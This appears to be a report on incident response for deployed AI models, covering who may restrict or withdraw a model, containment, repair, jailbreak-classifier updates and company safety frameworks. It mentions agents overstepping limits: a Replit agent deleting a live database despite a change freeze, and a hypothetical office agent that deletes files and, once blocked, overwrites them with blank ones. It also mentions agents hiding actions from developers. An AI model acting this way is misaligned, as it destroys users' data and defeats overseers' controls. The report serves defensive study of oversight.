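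Some of the costs of withdrawal do not depend on how long it lasts, because customers' applications break as soon as the model disappears. Suppose this does $1 million of damage and the investigation will take ten hours. Withdrawal then costs $1.5 million in total and prevents $20 million of harm if the problem is real, so the threshold rises from 2.5% to 7.5%. It would be higher still for a very short investigation, which is another reason to start with a narrow restriction.

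The formula should include only the harm that the restriction would prevent. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5, that attackers could get the same help from other models, was largely an argument about how much harm a restriction would prevent. If a restriction prevents only a quarter of the harm, the threshold in the example rises from 2.5% to 10%.

The company may also leave out losses that the public would count. It bears much of the cost of a restriction, while outsiders may suffer most of the harm from a failure. A company that expected to pay for only a tenth of the harm, and counted no other harm, would wait until p reached 25% before restricting the model. The company should therefore write estimates of harm to outsiders into its plan before an incident, and count its customers' losses as part of the cost of a restriction.

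Some harms, such as a death or the exposure of private conversations, have no accepted price. Managers can still use the formula to see what they are accepting. If they refuse to spend $50,000 an hour to remove a 1% chance of harm, they are treating that harm as costing less than $5 million an hour. They may find this hard to defend if the harm is several deaths.

For the gravest dangers, a company can set a fixed rule instead of putting a value on the harm. In an example from O'Brien and colleagues, the company acts on demonstrable evidence that someone is using the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or using similar methods to design a harmless organism. It calls an emergency meeting and limits the model to safety-critical customers. Everyone else gets an older model until the repair is ready. The responders only have to judge whether the evidence meets the rule.

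### Who may order each restriction

The table shows a proposed division of authority based on these costs. The duty executive is an on-call senior manager who is not responsible for the product. The time limits are illustrative, and a company should test them in drills.

| Action | Who may order it | Review due | If the decision-maker does not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an account or one type of request | On-call responder | Within 24 hours, by the commander | A backup commander reviews it |
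| Turn off a tool, tighten a filter, change the system prompt or limit traffic for everyone | On-call responder, who tells the commander at once | Within 4 hours, by the commander | A backup commander reviews it |
| Roll back to an earlier version | Incident commander | Within 12 hours, by the duty executive | The on-call responder may order it after 15 minutes |
| Withdraw the model from all but safety-critical customers | Incident commander | Within 4 hours, by the duty executive | The on-call responder may order it after 15 minutes |
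| Withdraw the model from everyone | Duty executive | Within 24 hours, by the chief executive | The commander may order it after 15 minutes |
| Keep the model off for more than a week | Chief executive | Within 30 days, by the board | The model stays off and the board decides |
| Retire the model permanently | Board | None | The model stays off until the board meets |
| Restore a model after rollback or withdrawal | Commander and duty executive together, with the chief executive after a full withdrawal | Within 24 hours of restoration, by the commander | The restriction stays in place |

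Under this division, OpenAI's on-call staff could have changed GPT-4o's system prompt themselves, and a commander could have ordered the rollback.

If nobody carries out a review in time, the restriction should continue and the decision should pass to the next level up. If the restriction lapsed instead, a possibly dangerous model would return to service because someone missed a call. However, letting restrictions continue by default means that a forgotten one could last for months, so the company should treat a missed review as a separate failure and record who was due to carry it out.

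A responder who needs permission to withdraw the model should impose the strongest measure within their authority while they wait. In the earlier example, with a 20% chance of a real problem and the narrow measure in place, a 15-minute wait has an expected cost of about $9,000, which seems reasonable for an executive's judgement. The expected cost of an hour's wait with no restriction would be about 40 times as much.

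The table does not cover orders from outside the company. According to aicentral, requests to Fable 5 were failing within five hours of the US government's directive. A company that receives such an order needs someone on duty who can confirm it is genuine, get legal advice and have engineers carry it out.

### Why stopping should need fewer approvals than resuming

Each extra approval adds delay, which usually costs more when withdrawing a model than when restoring it. With the earlier figures and a 10% chance of a real problem, delaying withdrawal by an hour saves the $50,000 cost of withdrawal but causes $200,000 of expected harm, a net expected cost of $150,000. If engineers then repair the model and reduce the chance of harm to 1%, delaying its return by an hour costs $50,000 but avoids $20,000 of expected harm. The net expected cost is only $30,000, so it is easier to justify requiring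 a second person's approval.

That person will also have more evidence. When an alert arrives, an executive often knows no more than the responder. Before a restart, there should be a diagnosis and test results, which someone outside the response can check for mistakes. The outside check matters because the engineers who made the repair want it to have worked, and customers are asking for their service back.

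OpenAI needed another opinion before restarting its cybersecurity tests in July 2026. But another approver would have helped only if they had known about the agents' message board, so someone who studies the model's behaviour should take part in the decision.

O'Brien and colleagues call for an "extremely high bar" before a company restores a model that has proved capable of catastrophic failure. They want extensive testing, ideally with outside auditors, and the option of never restoring the model. They warn that contracts guaranteeing a minimum level of service could push a company to restore the model too soon, and suggest that these contracts include exceptions for emergencies.

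Covid-19 vaccine trials worked on a similar principle. According to the paper, a researcher who saw a participant fall ill reported it to the company, which had to inform the US regulator and an independent safety board. Either the company or the board could pause the trial if it found the event worrying. Before the trial could restart, the board investigated and made a recommendation, which regulators reviewed. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials. O'Brien and colleagues accept that this process can be cumbersome and that the AstraZeneca case was controversial.

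Too many approvals for a restart can also discourage people from stopping a model. A responder who expects a four-hour pause to become a three-week withdrawal will hesitate to order it. Soon after stopping a model, the company can reduce this problem by writing down what evidence would allow a restart and who will judge it. If the alert proves false, the commander and duty executive should be able to restore service the same day. A company with a safety advisory group and a board committee, as OpenAI has, could involve them only in serious cases.

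### Objections to giving responders this power

Acting on low probabilities means acting on many false alarms. Suppose a team receives 40 alerts, each with a 2.5% chance of being real, and each takes four hours to investigate. If it withdraws the model every time, it spends $8 million and can expect to prevent $8 million of harm, so it breaks even by this measure. But its customers lose the service 40 times, on average 39 of them because of false alarms. Many customers would leave, and staff would stop taking the alerts seriously.

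The narrow measure does much better over the same 40 alerts, costing $800,000 and preventing $6.4 million of harm. A company that has prepared such measures will rarely need to withdraw a model on weak evidence. If a company can only switch the model off, the objection is strong, and the remedy is to build better controls.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a shutdown could cause deaths in certain industries. Their main protection is a list of safety-critical customers who keep access, but this will not always work. In another of their hypothetical cases, the company considers keeping those customers connected but decides against it because attackers could take over their accounts. The customers then need a fallback, such as an older model, conventional software or staff who can do the work.

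Withdrawing a model can also upset ordinary customers after it returns. Rambler's *Пользователи оказались недовольны возвращением ИИ Fable 5* (2026), a Russian news report, describes complaints from subscribers who had been promised two weeks with the model by Anthropic. They got about ten days, and after the suspension they could use it for only half of their weekly allowance. These harms are real, but mild enough that a company should accept them if the danger is serious.

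A second objection is that responders do not know the business. An engineer may not realise that a restriction will stop a customer's payroll that night. The company can deal with much of this beforehand by listing which customers depend on which features and estimating the cost of losing each feature. O'Brien and colleagues also advise companies to settle refunds before release, so that fear of the expense does not prevent a necessary restriction. Executives know more about the business, but they have more reason to hope that an alert is false. A review within four hours uses their knowledge without delaying the first response.

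Competitive pressure is harder to address. A company that withdraws a model may lose customers to a less careful one, and the withdrawal achieves less if open models soon gain the same dangerous ability. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies share information across the industry and perhaps set up a mutual insurance scheme, like those shipowners use, to cover part of a company's losses. Neither measure would help a responder whose company had not already joined.

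A company can keep some customers from leaving by offering them another of its models. When Fable 5 went offline, the error messages directed users to Claude Opus 4.8. Few customers are likely to change supplier over a four-hour restriction. The risk of losing customers to rivals grows with the length of a withdrawal, and in the table, executives and the board decide on longer withdrawals.

### The qualified person for drug safety

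European drug law relies on a named person to handle a similar problem. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) requires every company with permission to sell a medicine to have a qualified person for drug safety "permanently and continuously at his disposal". It separately requires manufacturers to have a qualified person for production. The directive is still in force, although the European Parliament (2024) has voted on a proposal to replace it.

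Training slides from DCVMN (2019), a network of vaccine makers in developing countries, describe a company's drug-safety person as personally responsible by law for a product's safety. This person must live in the European Economic Area and be the authorities' single point of contact, 24 hours a day. The company must prove to regulators that someone holds the role.

The EU's detailed rules, *Minimum requirements for the quality systems for the performance of pharmacovigilance activities*, require the company to give this person "sufficient authority to influence" its safety work and the system that controls the quality of that work. The company must also set out the person's duties in a job description, show their position on an organisational chart and provide instructions for urgent cases. But the rules do not give the person a right to withdraw a medicine on their own, so the role is closer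 to what Carnegie Mellon calls shared authority than to full authority. Slides from the Drug Information Association, which trains people in the industry, warn that someone with responsibility but no power has only liability.

An AI developer could usefully copy the permanent contact and the written position in the hierarchy. With both in place on the evening of the Fable 5 order, officials would have known whom to call, and that person would have known whom to alert. The company would need a rota of deputies, since nobody can answer every call for years.

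Influence alone would be too weak for an AI failure that spreads within hours. The person, or the deputy on duty, would need at least the commander's power to restrict the model first and argue about it afterwards. The case for copying personal legal responsibility is more doubtful. It would make the person harder to ignore, but someone who can be punished for missing a danger and not for a needless shutdown will tend to shut models down too often. A developer could instead hold the person accountable for following the plan and recording the reasons for each decision, including decisions to leave a model running.

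## Containing a failure and repairing it

A responder with the authority to restrict a model must still choose a restriction that works. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish containing a failure from remediation, which fixes its source. Even if containment has failed, for example because a user has already circulated a dangerous design, the company can use remediation to keep the next user from getting one.

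### The five classes of deployment correction

O'Brien and colleagues sort deployment corrections into five classes. The speeds in the table are illustrative, and are for a company that hosts the model and has already built the controls.

| Class | Examples | Speed | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block an account, or serve only approved customers | Seconds to minutes | Innocent people who share an address or employer with the offender |
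| Limits on frequency | Cap prompts or tool calls per hour | Minutes | Heavy users, especially those running agents |
| Limits on capabilities or features | Filter outputs, or stop customers from fine-tuning the model | Minutes for an existing switch, days for a new filter | Everyone who relied on the feature |
| Limits on uses | Cut off a tool, or ban use in medicine | Minutes for a tool, weeks for a ban | Honest customers in the affected field |
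| Shutdown | Withdraw the model | Minutes to hours | Every customer |

Restricting who can use a model suits harm caused by a few people. The developer can block them by internet address or verified identity, but they may open new accounts, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did. The developer may also be unable to identify people who reach the model through a customer's application, unless the customer checks identities and shares the data. An allowlist, which admits only approved customers, avoids this problem but does nothing about a fault in the model. In O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical night-time incident, approved customers still got unrelated answers to about 15% of their requests.

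People who are blocked learn that the company has noticed them. Security teams sometimes leave an intruder connected for a while to learn who they are and what they want. An AI developer could do the same with a suspicious account, provided that the model gives the user nothing dangerous in the meantime.

Limiting how often a system can respond or act slows harm that depends on volume, such as mass-produced disinformation, and gives reviewers time to catch up. It does little when a single answer or action causes the damage. For example, an agent limited to ten actions an hour can still delete a company's accounts with its first action.

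Limits on capabilities can be more precise. Shortening the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, makes long and complicated tasks harder. Limits on autonomy let an agent propose a step but not carry it out. Output filters block particular material, such as code that resembles malicious software, but also block harmless code that looks similar. Developers can try to train a dangerous ability out of the model, but O'Brien and colleagues caution that training on human feedback steers a model away from certain outputs without removing the ability.

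If a dangerous use depends on a tool such as web browsing, engineers can block that use within minutes by switching the tool off. A ban on medical use, by contrast, stops only customers who obey it or whose line of business the developer knows.

Shutdown stops every use of the model on the company's own computers. The company can withdraw the model from sale, cut power to the machines, destroy the model, or promise to keep it off until an independent reviewer approves its return. It may also have to withdraw earlier versions if nobody knows whether they share the fault. Shutdown can't reverse what agents have already done.

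Developers can combine these measures. For example, they could let outside auditors keep access to the full model and permission to fine-tune it, while giving everyone else a restricted version.

### Fallbacks for customers who depend on the model

O'Brien and colleagues recommend writing fallback plans into contracts or terms of use, at least for customers whose loss of service could endanger people. These terms should also allow the developer to restrict the model in an emergency. The developer then contacts those customers first, and a government agency could coordinate the switch to fallbacks where critical infrastructure is involved.

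An earlier model is the easiest substitute, but it may fail in the same way. In the hypothetical night-time incident, the company refuses to bring back any earlier model until it has checked each one for the same behaviour. Conventional software or human staff are less likely to share the fault, but they may not be able to handle the volume.

Suppose a customer's agent handles 5,000 requests a day and a person needs ten minutes for each. Replacing the agent completely would take 104 people working eight-hour shifts. If only 5% of the requests are urgent, six people could handle those while the other requests wait. The customer therefore needs a way to recognise urgent requests without the model, and should practise using it. For some tasks no fallback is good enough. O'Brien and colleagues give the decision to launch a nuclear weapon as a case where it may be safer to limit the role of AI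 from the start.

### Three stages of one invented failure

Microsoft divides the response into the first hour, the first day, and the following days or weeks. A hypothetical office agent carries out 10 million tasks a day. After an update, it deletes a file it should have kept in one task out of 5,000, which makes 2,000 harmful tasks a day, or about 83 an hour.

In the first hour, the team turns off the agent's delete function for every customer. The agent can still read and draft documents. Engineers make the change in the file service, because a new system prompt might not reach agents already halfway through a task. They also stop customers' recycle bins from emptying automatically, so that the files in them can still be recovered.

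Microsoft's target is to have at least one containment action that responders can carry out within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, even if they don't know the cause. The target is sensible, but it excludes the time before the declaration. If staff spend six hours debating whether the complaints amount to an incident, the agent damages another 500 tasks, and the team can still meet the target.

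During the first day, the team looks for related failures. Microsoft recommends using software to search for patterns. In the example, the search shows that some agents, unable to delete files, have started overwriting them with blank ones. The team now requires the user's confirmation for any action that destroys a file's contents, and lists every account affected so far.

Over the following weeks, engineers discover that the update rewarded the agent for leaving folders tidy, and that the agent often treated a request to "clean up" a shared folder as permission to delete files from it. They change the training and redesign the file service so that the agent can only move files to a store where users can recover them. Microsoft regards lists of blocked inputs as useful in an emergency but not as a lasting solution.

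Each stage needs an owner and written conditions for moving to the next. Here, the first stage might end once the service has recorded no deletions for two hours, and the second might end once the team has blocked every known variant. Microsoft concedes that companies with little experience of managing incidents may not keep up this discipline.

### Four ways to repair a model

The quickest repair is a new system prompt. Engineers could tell the office agent never to delete a file unless the user names it. But the model may not follow this instruction every time, and the new wording may have side effects. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (Iyer, 2026) lists a separate type of failure in which small prompt changes alter an agent's behaviour across many other tasks.

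An updated classifier could check each proposed deletion against the user's request. The update takes hours or days and doesn't change the agent's tendency to delete files. False alarms also interrupt legitimate work, as Fable 5's customers found.

Rollback works well if an update introduced the fault and the company still has the old version, but it also brings back the old version's faults. It may fail if the cause is a component that another company changed, or information that long-running agents have stored since the update.

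Retraining can change the tendency itself, but it is slow and may damage other abilities. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes this problem in safety classifiers. Retraining one from scratch is very expensive, while training it only on a new threat can make it worse at recognising old ones. Most serious failures will therefore need a quick repair to contain them while engineers prepare a slower one.

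### Classifiers that learn from a few failures

A response team usually has only a few examples of a new way to bypass its safeguards. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether a few examples are enough to block a whole family of similar attacks. They used six known families of attack and three language models, each with a classifier that screened incoming requests. They gave the defences one or more successful examples from each family, and a language model then wrote up to 1,000 variations on each family for the defences to learn from.

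"Rapid Response: Mitigating LLM Jailbreaks with a Few Examples" compared five defences, including automatically written text filters and extra wording added to the user's prompt. The best defence was to train a classifier further on generated variations of known attacks, mixed with harmless requests. After a single example from each family of attacks, this cut the success rate of similar attacks more than 240-fold, and that of altered versions the defence had not seen more than 15-fold. Without the generated variations, attacks of both kinds still succeeded about 12% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the classifier was trained on the full set. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

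The experiment assumed that someone would recognise each successful attack afterwards. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that rapid response may not be enough when a single harmful answer can do great damage, because the defence adapts only after an attack has succeeded. The models they tested are now old, and later work has moved from a fixed set of attacks to continual updating.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports a classifier that learned one attack after another and still blocked an average of 98%. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, found that it never reacted to two new kinds of harmful content that people asked for in ordinary language, because it updates itself when a request looks unusual. This explanation is plausible, although some of the researchers work for Sangfor, a security company with a competing system.

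Sangfor's system has updated the company's commercial classifier since April 2026. Staff confirm that a threat is real and supply at least 30 examples. Language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training samples, and the system keeps those the current classifier gets wrong or is unsure about, plus some of the easier ones. It then trains a new classifier on these and on samples kept from earlier threats. The system releases the new classifier only if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one. The score accounts for both missed threats and false alarms.

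An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the remaining one, which involved a language that the sample-writing models handled poorly, and staff took over. The five-point allowance applies to each update separately, so losses could in principle build up. Over the six updates that Ming and colleagues describe in detail, however, scores on earlier threats fell by less than one point.

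These are the company's own figures, and the 16 to 24 hours exclude the time before anyone notices a threat. The system also handles only single requests and exchanges, so it could miss harm that develops over a long conversation. Sangfor did not use Peng and colleagues' test, so nobody can say how much better its defence is. But Sangfor provides evidence from real customers' traffic, which the 2024 experiment did not.

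*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to correct agents without retraining. The system turns users' reports of mistakes into written rules, and a language model uses the relevant ones to decide whether to allow or refuse an action. In simulated use, the average score rose from 0.818 to 0.962 out of 1. When the researchers reversed 20% of the reported labels, the score still reached 0.917.

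Much of that resistance to bad reports comes from the system not trusting new rules too soon. A rule that has been right once has a perfect record but very little evidence behind it, so Kim and colleagues use a cautious estimate of its accuracy. If every accuracy is equally likely at the start, and a rule has then been right s times and never wrong, there is a 95% chance that its true accuracy exceeds 0.05^(1/(s+1)). That threshold is 22% after one success and 76% after ten. When 20% of the labels were false, the system scored 0.854 if it used every rule it retrieved, little better than with no rules. A response team should be equally careful with its first few complaints, since some customers will report a deleted file after forgetting that they asked the agent to delete it.

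### What agents have already done

Rolling back the office agent would stop new deletions but would not restore the files already deleted. Iyer calls this "rollback asymmetry". A developer restores its own system, but its customers have already updated records, sent messages and made decisions based on the faulty version, and often nobody is responsible for correcting them. In one case Iyer documents, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database in 2025 despite an explicit freeze on changes. Rolling back the agent would not have recovered the data, because the earlier version did not contain it.

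Iyer proposes that the developer and the customer jointly name an owner for the connection between their systems. That person could coordinate a rollback on both sides and correct records that depend on faulty output. In Iyer's model of a team that runs autonomous agents, five kinds of failure had poor coverage, and naming owners for three neglected areas, including this connection, improved coverage of all five. The result rests on assumptions about how such teams work, not on observations of them, and only three engineering managers checked whether the model's categories matched their experience. The model gives a good reason to name an owner, but it doesn't measure how much harm that would prevent.

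The owner needs to know which actions are still reversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that engineers can always remove bad information from an agent's working context, but can only partly reverse the agent's changes to the outside world. *Task-State Governance* (2026) separates actions that software can reverse, actions it can only compensate for (such as sending a cancellation message after a mistaken notice), and actions that are permanent. These categories apply to the office agent as follows.

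| What the agent did | Remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Moved a file to the wrong folder | Move it back | Nothing, if nobody has changed it since |
| Deleted a file that has a backup | Restore the backup | Loss of work done after the backup |
| Told clients that a contract had ended | Send a correction | Clients may already have hired someone else |
| Deleted the only copy of a file | Recreate it or pay compensation | The original is gone |

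Even a simple restoration can do damage. If an employee has rewritten a missing report, an automatic restore might replace the new version with the old one, so the software should check for later changes first. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that agents restarted from a saved state may repeat actions they have already taken, such as issuing a payment twice.

Developers can make this work easier before release. One established method is to pair each step with a second step that reverses it, and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies this to agents. Actions that can't be reversed this way need explicit authorisation. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes sorting actions into five classes by how reversible they are. By default, the agent asks before taking any action in the three classes that are hardest to undo. This classification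 depends on the customer having reliable backups.

The survey also recommends linking every outside action to the information that led to it. With that record, the response team could list every file the faulty agent touched instead of waiting for each customer to notice a loss. The practice seems rare. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offered any way to roll back an agent's actions, though these were research publications, and commercial products may do better.

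### Checking a repair when outputs vary

A repaired model can pass a test by luck. Suppose engineers run the office agent on 3,000 ordinary tasks and it makes no wrongful deletions. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 clean runs would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The test rules out rates above roughly 0.1% with 95% confidence, but the true rate could still be slightly lower than that, which at 10 million tasks a day would mean nearly 10,000 failures a day.

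If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. The hypothetical agent failed in only 0.02% of tasks before the repair, so the unrepaired version would have had a 55% chance of passing this test. The team would need about 15,000 runs without a failure to show that the repair had lowered the failure rate.

Testing under the conditions that cause the failure is far more efficient. Suppose that one task in 1,000 is a request to clean up a shared folder, and that the faulty agent wrongly deleted files in 20% of these tasks. It would have had less than a 5% chance of passing 14 of them in a row. If the repaired agent completes 3,000 without a failure, the 0.1% limit on its failure rate applies only to clean-up requests. Across all tasks, that is at most one such failure in a million, or ten a day.

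This works only for causes that the team knows about. Engineers should vary the wording, the files and the tools, because they learn little about other prompts from 3,000 runs of the same one. Microsoft likewise advises testing under varied conditions. The team should also check that the agent still deletes files when a user does want them deleted, since an agent that refused every request would also pass the safety test.

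No set of tests will cover everything customers do, so the team should restore service gradually and watch for failures at each step. The table assumes that each step takes one day and that no failures occur.

| Step | Tasks observed | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate in full use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 1% of normal use | 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
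| 10% of normal use | 1 million | 0.0003% | 30 |
| Full use | 10 million | 0.00003% | 3 |

If the true failure rate were 0.1%, a day at 1% of normal use would cause about 100 failures, and the team would almost certainly notice some of them. An immediate return to full service would cause about 10,000 in a day. Customers with a working fallback are good candidates for the first step, but the group also needs to resemble the other customers.

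The figures are correct only if the team learns of every failure. If it learns of only one in ten, each limit is ten times higher. Some customers won't miss a deleted file until they prepare their monthly accounts, so a watch period that relies on complaints should last at least a month. If every deletion were logged, reviewers could check them within a day.

Microsoft recommends a watch period after each stage of the response, with explicit conditions for ending it. The team should set those conditions before it sees the results, including what happens after a single failure. For example, the team might go back a step if the AI wrongly deletes one file, but would not do so for one clumsy sentence.

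Monitoring is a poor safeguard against very rare disasters. At full use, a failure that occurs once in 100 million tasks would happen about every ten days, and the team would need 300 million tasks without a failure, or 30 days, to rule out that rate. If one such failure could destroy a hospital's records, the test itself would put those records at risk. For harm on that scale, the developer should remove the agent's ability to permanently delete records, however well the repaired model performs.

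## How the team fits with a company's safety framework

A company's safety framework sets the rules for judging, before release, whether a model's safeguards are strong enough for what it can do. An incident may show that this judgement was wrong, and repairing the model does not settle whether the company should have released it. Responders need the framework to know which safeguards must hold, and the people who run the framework need to know when one has failed.

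### What a framework gives the responders

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold when it significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. It reaches "Critical" when it creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development as well.

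Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two cover AI that can help people with basic technical training make chemical and biological weapons, and AI that can replace the rare experts needed to invent new ones. The other two cover misaligned AI with access to sensitive systems, and AI that automates research.

A response team can build these dangers into its severity scale. A gap in the filter against biological weapons should get top priority even if nobody has exploited it yet, because the company relied on that filter when it released the model.

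But the thresholds don't cover most of a response team's work. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May to explain how it meets Californian and EU rules, includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses. The Tumbler Ridge shooting fell below both thresholds. OpenAI had also dropped persuasion from its tracked categories nine days before the GPT-4o update. None of Anthropic's thresholds covers the cyberattacks at issue in the Fable 5 dispute. A team that ranked incidents by its company's framework alone would have given all three a low priority.

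Under the governance framework, OpenAI records why it considers the risks of each release acceptable and which foreseeable conditions could undermine that conclusion. Responders could use this record to set up an alert for each condition. For example, if the company assumed that banned users could not return in large numbers, a rise in banned users returning should trigger an alert to both the team and whoever approved the release.

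### How an incident undermines a release decision

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, distinguish three kinds of argument that a developer can use:

- Inability: the model cannot do the dangerous thing.
- Control: safeguards prevent the harm even if the model is capable of it.
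- Alignment: the model is unlikely to attempt it.

If a user gets past a filter, the control argument is in doubt, but the inability and alignment arguments may still hold. If the model gives better laboratory advice than it did in tests, the inability argument fails, and the company may have chosen its safeguards for a weaker model than the one it released. If an agent hides its actions from its developer, the alignment argument is in doubt, possibly for every model trained in the same way.

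Some release decisions depend on how quickly the response team works. One argument OpenAI accepts is that monitoring will catch malicious users before they do an unacceptable amount of harm. Its examples of evidence include how quickly human reviewers act and how long engineers take to patch a newly discovered bypass. If a company assumed that patches would take a day but the last three each took a week, its assessment is wrong even if the filter is no weaker. The team should therefore report its response times for all incidents, including harmless ones, to the people who run the framework.

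### The frameworks compared

The table compares Anthropic's version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, with OpenAI's 2025 framework and its 2026 governance framework.

| Point | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring after release | Threat intelligence, bug bounties and attempts by testers to defeat the safeguards | Automated monitoring, human review, and reports from staff, users, regulators and the press |
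| Speed of remedy | No fixed deadline | No fixed deadline, but time to patch is a suggested measure |
| Triggers for reassessment | A regular report every three to six months, or a significantly more capable or riskier model | Evidence that safeguards are not working, or, for models under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident that undermines the earlier assessment |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group |
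| If safeguards fail | Noteworthy changes appear in the next report, with no automatic withdrawal | The company checks the evidence and reviews the safeguards, with no automatic withdrawal |

The companies differ most in what triggers a new risk assessment. Anthropic regularly assesses its models and safeguards in a Risk Report. It also promises an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. The policy does not list a bypass of an existing safeguard as a trigger. Anthropic must describe noteworthy lapses, including temporary ones, in its next Risk Report, but that could be months away. It can act sooner, as it did with Fable 5, but a responder who wants to reopen an assessment after a bypass has no specific trigger to cite.

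A responder has more to cite in OpenAI's wording. Its governance framework also requires the company to decide every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models, with exceptions for cases such as a model that is about to be replaced. The framework describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which covers triage, escalation and repair. A written review after an incident is optional, so the people who run the framework may never receive a full account of a smaller one.

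Google DeepMind ties its safeguards to critical capability levels. Under the September 2025 version of its framework, a company governance body must accept the safety case before an external release. Monitoring after release can lead to changes in the safety case, and material changes go back to that body for review. This gives a response team a clear way to bring its findings to the governance body, if it can get the resulting change classed as material.

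OpenAI's published text may also be out of date. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that the company considered its original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack autonomously. Three months earlier, OpenAI had called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Responders need to know which internal rules are in force during an incident, and they may not be able to learn this from the public version.

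### What became of Anthropic's stricter promises

Anthropic's policy used to be more demanding about speed. From October 2024, its ASL-3 standard for more dangerous models included rapid remediation, which meant the company had to show that it would find and fix bypasses promptly enough to stop them from giving attackers meaningful help towards a catastrophe. Anthropic's (2026) version history of the policy includes non-binding plans from the same month. Staff would patch a new bypass, or strengthen the model's prompt if no patch was ready, and pass difficult cases to human reviewers. They would then retrain the classifiers and test them against the new bypass.

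Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The company still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but the new policy's list of protections does not include a separate duty to fix bypasses promptly. The policy's recommendations for the whole industry still include similar measures for "quickly detecting and acting on" violations. Anthropic expects to meet that recommendation but does not guarantee it.

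The change may have little effect in practice, since Anthropic announced a team in July 2026 to watch around the clock for reports of bypasses. However, outsiders no longer have a standard for judging whether a repair is too slow.

The same rewrite removed a broader pledge. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy or store a model only if the model's abilities were far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic now promises to delay a model in much narrower circumstances. One is when it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay development and release until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead.

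Anthropic changed its promise to pause from unconditional to conditional, arguing that a pause by one company could leave the least careful developers to set the pace. A commenter in a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong called the change "massive". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not keep. It also warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

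Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. A duty to pause would be more useful to a response team, because a commander who wants to withdraw a profitable model has a stronger case if a rule requires it. But GovAI's point is fair, because responders who rely on a rule may lose time if executives abandon it under pressure. A company that will not publicly promise to pause can still put firm conditions for withdrawal in its response plan.

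### How the frameworks scored in 2025

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

Two of the four groups of criteria are relevant to incident response. Risk treatment covers safeguards and continuous monitoring, and risk governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The "best of all" column shows the score a hypothetical company would get if it matched the best performer on every criterion.

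| Group | Median | Best of all |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The large gap between companies in governance suggests that they could improve by copying one another, without new research. Anthropic scored 75% for having a senior officer responsible for risk. G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25%, and the median was zero. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit.

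Stelling and colleagues also found that companies often use phrases such as "may consider" for major actions, including a pause, and do not make clear who has the final say or a veto. A responder may therefore escalate a finding without knowing who has to act on it. Most companies scored near zero on plans to identify previously unknown risks, which are among the risks a response team is most likely to meet first.

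The study rates documents, and a company's practice may be better or worse. For example, Anthropic's own review in 2024 reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months. The study's scores show whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and they involve subjective judgement. They are also out of date, because Anthropic has since rewritten its policy and OpenAI has published its governance framework.

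### Who decides at OpenAI

In November 2026 OpenAI described four layers of protection: model alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block harmful output or actions, and monitoring. It reviews safety at each stage and relies on different layers as a model moves towards release. During research the main protection is the sandbox, and training environments for frontier models no longer have live internet access. Employees can later connect a model to the internet, Slack and the company's code, so OpenAI then relies more on alignment and real-time monitoring.

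OpenAI has also built a "Control Room" that can stop research models from producing output within 35 seconds of an order. It works through the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not depend on each experiment having its own off switch. This could have helped after the Hugging Face attack, when staff kept finding copies of the model, but it does not shorten the time before someone gives the order.

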